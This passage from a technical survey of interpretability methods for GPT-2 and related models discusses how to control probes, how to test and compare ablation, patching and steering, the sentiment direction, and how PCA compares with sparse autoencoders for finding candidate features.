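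The example proves that a system can use information without storing it in a readable form, but gives little reason to expect this in GPT-2. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this kind of extra computation may push neural networks towards simpler formats. GPT-2's design also makes readable formats more likely, because every attention layer and MLP starts by applying a linear map to the normalised hidden state.

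They still see value in analysing representations. The easy feature that PCA finds does affect the network's behaviour, and two networks that share it look alike because they share part of their computation. But it is hard to show that a list of features is complete. Interventions don't fully solve this, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on with PCA, regression or clustering, and so test only what those methods found. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the others and make that feature look like the only cause.

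Their main recommendation is to describe the behaviour as completely as possible and then check which parts of it the known features explain. In the toy network, this would quickly show that the top components don't explain the odd-or-even answers. The same check is much harder for GPT-2, whose behaviour covers most of written English.

### Decoding with a control

Testing a probe on held-out data is the weakest of the common tests because it doesn't change the model, but it still needs a control. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the control task, which tests how well a probe can memorise random labels. For part-of-speech tagging on the first layer of ELMo, they drew random tags in proportion to how common the 45 real tags are. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

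| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large MLP learns meaningless tags nearly as well. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, didn't reliably help, but using a much smaller hidden layer did.

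Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier for a probe to identify the word. The same problem should arise in GPT-2, where word identity explains less of the variance in deeper layers. Selectivity could then rise with depth even if the grammatical information stayed the same.

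High selectivity shows that a probe isn't just memorising words, but the probe may still be detecting a correlated property, such as position. Barez and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they interpret high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position. Its probes predict whether patching in a particular hidden state will succeed, and success is more common at earlier positions, so one control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position.

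The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases. The average margin was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A position control would also suit GPT-2, whose hidden states contain so much information about position.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a doubt about using random tags as a control. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The control works only if success on random tags comes from the probe alone. But a hidden state that makes the word easy to identify also helps the probe learn random tags, so the control score partly measures the representation.

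### Changing the state during a run

The other three tests change the hidden state and measure the output. In the formulas below, $v$ is the direction under test scaled to length 1, $m$ is the average state, and $h_A$ is the state from another prompt.

| Test | New hidden state | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $h - ((h-m)\cdot v)\,v$ | The output depends on differences along $v$ |
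| Patching | $h + ((h_A-h)\cdot v)\,v$ | Swapping the value along $v$ swaps the behaviour |
| Steering | $h + \alpha v$ | Moving along $v$ pushes the output in a predicted direction |

Ablation shows only that the model's performance got worse. Patching is more convincing because it tests for a specific change, such as a positive answer becoming negative, and uses a value along $v$ that occurred in a real run. The weekday experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were of this general type. Steering can show that the effect grows smoothly with $\alpha$, but a large $\alpha$ produces hidden states that never occur with ordinary text.

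A simpler form of ablation removes the whole projection, $(h\cdot v)\,v$, instead of its deviation from the average. This is risky in GPT-2 because the hidden states share a large offset. If their projections along $v$ are about 50, with a standard deviation of 2, this ablation moves each state by about 50, or 25 standard deviations. The damage to the model would then mostly come from removing the offset.

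Each test also needs a control that uses random directions. For steering, this is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. Ablation needs more care, because a random direction in 768 dimensions accounts for only 0.13% of the variance on average. If $v$ accounts for 30%, ablating it removes about 230 times as much variance and might do more damage for that reason alone. A fairer control moves the state as far as ablating $v$ does, but in a random direction.

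Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that ablating a probe's direction often leaves the information in place. Suppose the hidden state stores a property $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate gives $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ from the second. The ablation breaks the output if the later layers use the first coordinate and leaves it unchanged if they use the second, so its effect on the output doesn't show whether the model depends on $y$.

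In every case that Jiang checked, a new probe could still recover the information after the original probe's direction was ablated. The models were small and trained on formal tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. On the bracket task, the ablation reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, but a newly trained probe was as accurate as before. Retraining the probe after an ablation takes little compute and shows whether the information is still there.

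A stronger test is to remove probe directions one at a time until no linear probe beats chance, and then delete all of them while the model runs. In two pretrained models, this reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while deleting random subspaces of the same dimension reduced it by less than 0.03. Jiang's models included Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers and a width of 768, like GPT-2 small. The method removes only what a linear probe can detect, so the model might still encode the property in a nonlinear form.

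Standardisation can make a single-direction test meaningless. To apply a probe trained on standardised states to the raw states, each weight must be divided by its coordinate's standard deviation, which emphasises coordinates that hardly vary. In one Mamba model (a type of recurrent network), the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one, and ablating it lowered accuracy by 0.02%, while ablating the full set of probe directions removed nearly all of the accuracy. GPT-2's coordinates have very unequal variances, so the same could easily happen in GPT-2.

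The layer where a property is easiest to decode may be the wrong place to intervene. In every pretrained model Jiang studied, probe accuracy peaked several blocks after the layer where ablation did the most damage.

### The sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, followed one direction in GPT-2 small from discovery to intervention. They used short artificial film reviews with a positive or negative adjective and a matching verb, ending in "This movie is". From the hidden states at 55 training adjectives, they estimated a sentiment direction in five ways:

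- the first principal component
- the difference between the positive and negative averages
- the difference between the centres of two clusters found by K-means, which uses no labels
- the weights of a logistic regression probe
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patch changes the model's answer most

In GPT-2 small's first layer, the cosines between these five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while a random direction's cosine with any of them was at most 0.024. Tigges and colleagues took this as a sign that all five approximate a single direction.

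The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems because they share the same data. If two groups of vectors are far enough apart, the first principal component, the difference of means and the K-means direction must be nearly the same. Logistic regression also gives weights close to the difference of means when a strong penalty keeps them small, which may explain the cosine of 0.99 between the two. The close match with PCA shows that sentiment dominates the variance among these adjectives, but not that it does so in ordinary text, where many other properties vary. DAS is the only one of the five methods that uses the model's output, so its cosines with the others, from 0.73 to 0.87, are more informative.

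The directions also worked on other words. In a PCA plot fitted to the training adjectives, new adjectives and verbs mostly fell on the correct side. On ordinary web text, Tigges and colleagues took the tokens with the most extreme values along each direction and had GPT-4 judge their sentiment. The directions matched GPT-4's labels for 78% to 89% of these tokens, depending on the method, though people checked the labels only cursorily.

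For the causal test, they identified nine attention heads in GPT-2 small that handle the task. Some read the adjective and verb directly, and others collect sentiment at the word "movie", where later heads read it. They then patched this circuit at the adjective and verb with values from a review of the opposite sentiment.

| What they patched | Answers flipped | Fall in the score difference |
|---|---|---|
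| The sentiment direction only | 58.3% | 54.8% |
| All directions | 97% | 75% |

The score difference is the average score of positive next words minus that of negative ones. Patching one direction out of 768 changes this difference about 73% as much as patching all of them. This is good evidence that GPT-2 uses the direction for this task, and also that the direction isn't the whole mechanism.

Patching on the larger model pythia-1.4b shows that the five methods can find directions with high cosine similarity that still differ greatly in their effect on the model's output. The second column of results comes from real film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

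| Direction | Artificial reviews flipped | Real reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

Geometry explains part of the gap. Suppose the model uses direction $u$ for sentiment, and two prompts differ by an amount $d$ along $u$. Patching along another direction $v$, at an angle $\theta$ to $u$, moves the state by $d\cos\theta$ along $v$, which is only $d\cos^2\theta$ along $u$. The PCA and DAS directions in GPT-2 small had a cosine of 0.80. That is 22 standard deviations above chance, but patching at that cosine would transfer only 64% of the difference and could miss about a third of the causal effect.

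Every method did far better than a random direction. In Pythia-2.8b, ablating the sentiment direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy on real reviews from 100% to 62%, while ablating random directions changed it by less than 1%. Ablating the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18%. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so a researcher who recorded hidden states only at emotional words would have missed part of the mechanism.

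Steering also worked in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues prompted the model with an enthusiastic review and subtracted growing multiples of the direction in the first layer. The continuations gradually became negative, and were extremely negative at 17 times the direction. They used only one prompt, so this is much weaker evidence than the patching.

It is still uncertain whether there is only one sentiment direction. Tigges and colleagues suspected that it might split into more specific ones. When DAS could use two or three dimensions instead of one, the share of flipped answers on real reviews fell to 49.0% and 39.4%, but this could be due to overfitting to the artificial reviews. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the causal evidence for a shared direction but argues that it may not capture sentiment fully. It looks for differences beyond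 that direction by varying the sentiment and how it is expressed while keeping the described event fixed.

### A direction for word frequency

Another candidate comes from an informal analysis of an 11-layer model with a width of 768, trained with modded-nanogpt, an open project for training GPT-2-sized models. After 600 training steps, three coordinates of the final hidden state (275, 573 and 360) had much larger averages than the rest.

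The analysis found their role by working backwards from the output matrix $U$. It searched for the vector $w$ whose predictions come closest to the overall frequencies $f_j$ of the tokens in the training text, by minimising

$$L(w) = -\sum_j f_j \log \text{softmax}(Uw)_j$$

Only the exact token frequencies give the lowest possible loss, 7.66, while equal probabilities for all tokens give 10.8. The fitted vector reached 7.73, closing about 98% of the gap. It lay mainly along the same three coordinates, with roughly half its magnitude in coordinate 275. A state that points this way predicts common words regardless of context, so the analysis calls the vector an uncertainty vector. Neurons could move the state away from it when they recognise a particular fact, or towards it when they respond to ambiguous text.

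The fit is far too good to be chance. With a random output matrix, 768 adjustable numbers could match only about 1.5% of the variation in 50,000 log frequencies. But a direction like this is almost inevitable in this model. Its output layer has no bias term to give each token a fixed score, so the model has to represent word frequencies through its hidden states.

GPT-2's output layer has no bias, but its final LayerNorm adds a learned offset $b$ to every state, which adds a fixed amount, $E_j \cdot b$, to the score of each token $j$. GPT-2 could store word frequencies in these fixed amounts instead of in the three dominant coordinates of its last layer, so those coordinates can't be assumed to encode word frequency.

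The analysis also includes a possible explanation for why the direction settled on coordinate 275. The token for "the" makes up 3.36% of the training text and happened to start with a value of −3.72 on that coordinate. This pulled the coordinate's average down, which changed the output vectors of the words that often follow "the". The MLPs then pushed nearly all states further in the same direction. "The" accounts for −0.125 of the initial average of −0.22, so other tokens must have contributed too. If the explanation is right, changing that one starting value should make the direction settle elsewhere. A single 600-step run can't show whether this would happen or whether the pattern lasts through full training.

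The fit also does not show that the model uses the vector to express uncertainty. Moving the final state along $w$ changes the predictions by construction, because $w$ was fitted through the output matrix. The evidence would be stronger if states lay further along $w$ when the next word was hard to predict, and if patching a state's position along $w$ in an earlier layer changed the model's confidence.

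### Simplified models that fail on new data

A common way to test a PCA is to run the model with only the top components. If the predictions hardly change, those components seem to contain everything the model uses to make them. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on balanced brackets and code completion, simplified their internal representations by dimensionality reduction or clustering, and compared the simplified models with the originals. They found that the result depends on the test data.

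The simplified models matched the originals more closely on data like the training set than on data that required systematic generalisation. Sometimes the simplified version failed where the original generalised correctly, and sometimes it generalised better than the original. Both mismatches are equally misleading for someone trying to explain the original.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the harder test data requires complex features, which tend to have little variance and disappear when only the top components remain. For GPT-2, then, a good average loss on ordinary text isn't enough. A researcher who claims that ten components explain how GPT-2 handles verb agreement should also test them on sentences with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb.

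### Patches that create a new pathway

Patching can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch can change the output as expected by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$. Its hidden state is $h = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$. The first coordinate varies with $x$ but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third passes the number on. Suppose we patch from an input of 5, with hidden state (5, 0, 5), into an input of 1, with hidden state (1, 0, 1), along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The patched hidden state is (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch produced this output by using the difference between the inputs in the first coordinate to change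 the second, which is normally inactive. It seems to have found where the network stores the number, even though it left the third coordinate unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary". Earlier work found that attention heads in blocks 7 and 8, counting from 0, pass on the position of the repeated name, which later heads use to select the other name. The MLP in block 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction inside that MLP and another in the residual stream after the block. They then patched along each direction between prompts with the two names in opposite order.

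| What they patched | Fall in the score difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

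The score difference here is the correct name's score minus the repeated name's, and a fall of over 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The MLP direction seems to account for nearly half of the behaviour, but patching the entire MLP activation has no such effect. The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 values into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, most of the effect vanished. The residual-stream direction passed the same check, and they argue that patching there is less prone to the problem.

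Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see no reason why a sound description of the model should avoid directions that later layers ignore, since real hidden states vary in those directions. They also argue that the third coordinate, the one direction in the toy network that everyone accepts, fails the check. The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

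That calculation leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length of 0.45. Patching normally scales a direction to length 1 first, which makes the output exactly 5, so the third coordinate passes. But the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ passes too, because the toy network has only one output and the connected part of every direction lies along the same line. The check therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' wider point about the example, though for a different reason. This limitation doesn't carry over to GPT-2's MLP, whose output has 768 dimensions.

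They object that the MLP patch in the GPT-2 experiment flipped at most 4.2% of predictions, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In their own work on the larger model Alpaca, patches produced the expected answer about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that counting flips is too strict a measure, because several components contribute to the answer and three effects of that size together would change it.

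Much of the dispute is about what a patch should test. Patching this direction shows that someone can influence GPT-2 through it, to some extent. But the −8% from patching the whole activation is good evidence that the MLP doesn't pass on the position of the name in a normal run. Reporting the whole-component patch and the connected part beside any single-direction result lets readers judge both claims.

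### PCA or a sparse autoencoder for finding candidates

All of these tests need a direction to start from, and sparse autoencoders are the main alternative to PCA. PCA gives GPT-2 small at most 768 directions, all at right angles. A sparse autoencoder can learn many thousands, at any angle. For each state $x$, a common version minimises

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i z_i d_i\Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0$$

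where the $d_i$ are directions of length 1 and $\lambda$ penalises using too many of them. For a single feature of strength $a$, at right angles to the others, the best value is $z = a - \lambda/2$, or 0 if that is negative. The autoencoder therefore ignores any feature weaker than $\lambda/2$, however often it occurs.

Suppose one feature has strength 10 but appears at only one token in 1,000, and another has strength 1 and appears at half of all tokens. Their variances are about 0.1 and 0.25, so PCA ranks the common, weak feature first. With $\lambda = 4$, the autoencoder records the rare feature at a strength of 8 and drops the common one. An autoencoder is therefore better suited than PCA to finding strong but rare features, such as a direction for one particular topic.

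Using a sparse autoencoder instead of PCA doesn't solve the problem of the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders are also trained to reduce squared reconstruction error, so they favour high-variance features and may neglect others that the model needs. Agreement between PCA and an autoencoder is therefore not independent evidence that a feature matters.

PCA can still be a better choice than an autoencoder when the researcher already knows what to look for. Tigges and colleagues found the sentiment direction with PCA because they used only adjectives with clear sentiment, which made sentiment the main difference between the rows. On ordinary text, the leading components of GPT-2's states would probably reflect rogue dimensions and common words. An autoencoder doesn't need such carefully chosen examples, but the researcher then has to work out what each of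 its directions means.

An untrained network is also a useful control. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a linear probe could decode the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy before any training. An untrained GPT-2 likewise preserves much of each token's identity in the residual stream, so PCA or an autoencoder could find directions that match particular words.

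A fair comparison between the two would use the same number of directions from each, chosen on one set of texts and patched on another, with the states moved by equal distances. Directions that flip more answers than random ones are useful candidates, regardless of how much variance they explain or how easy they are to name.
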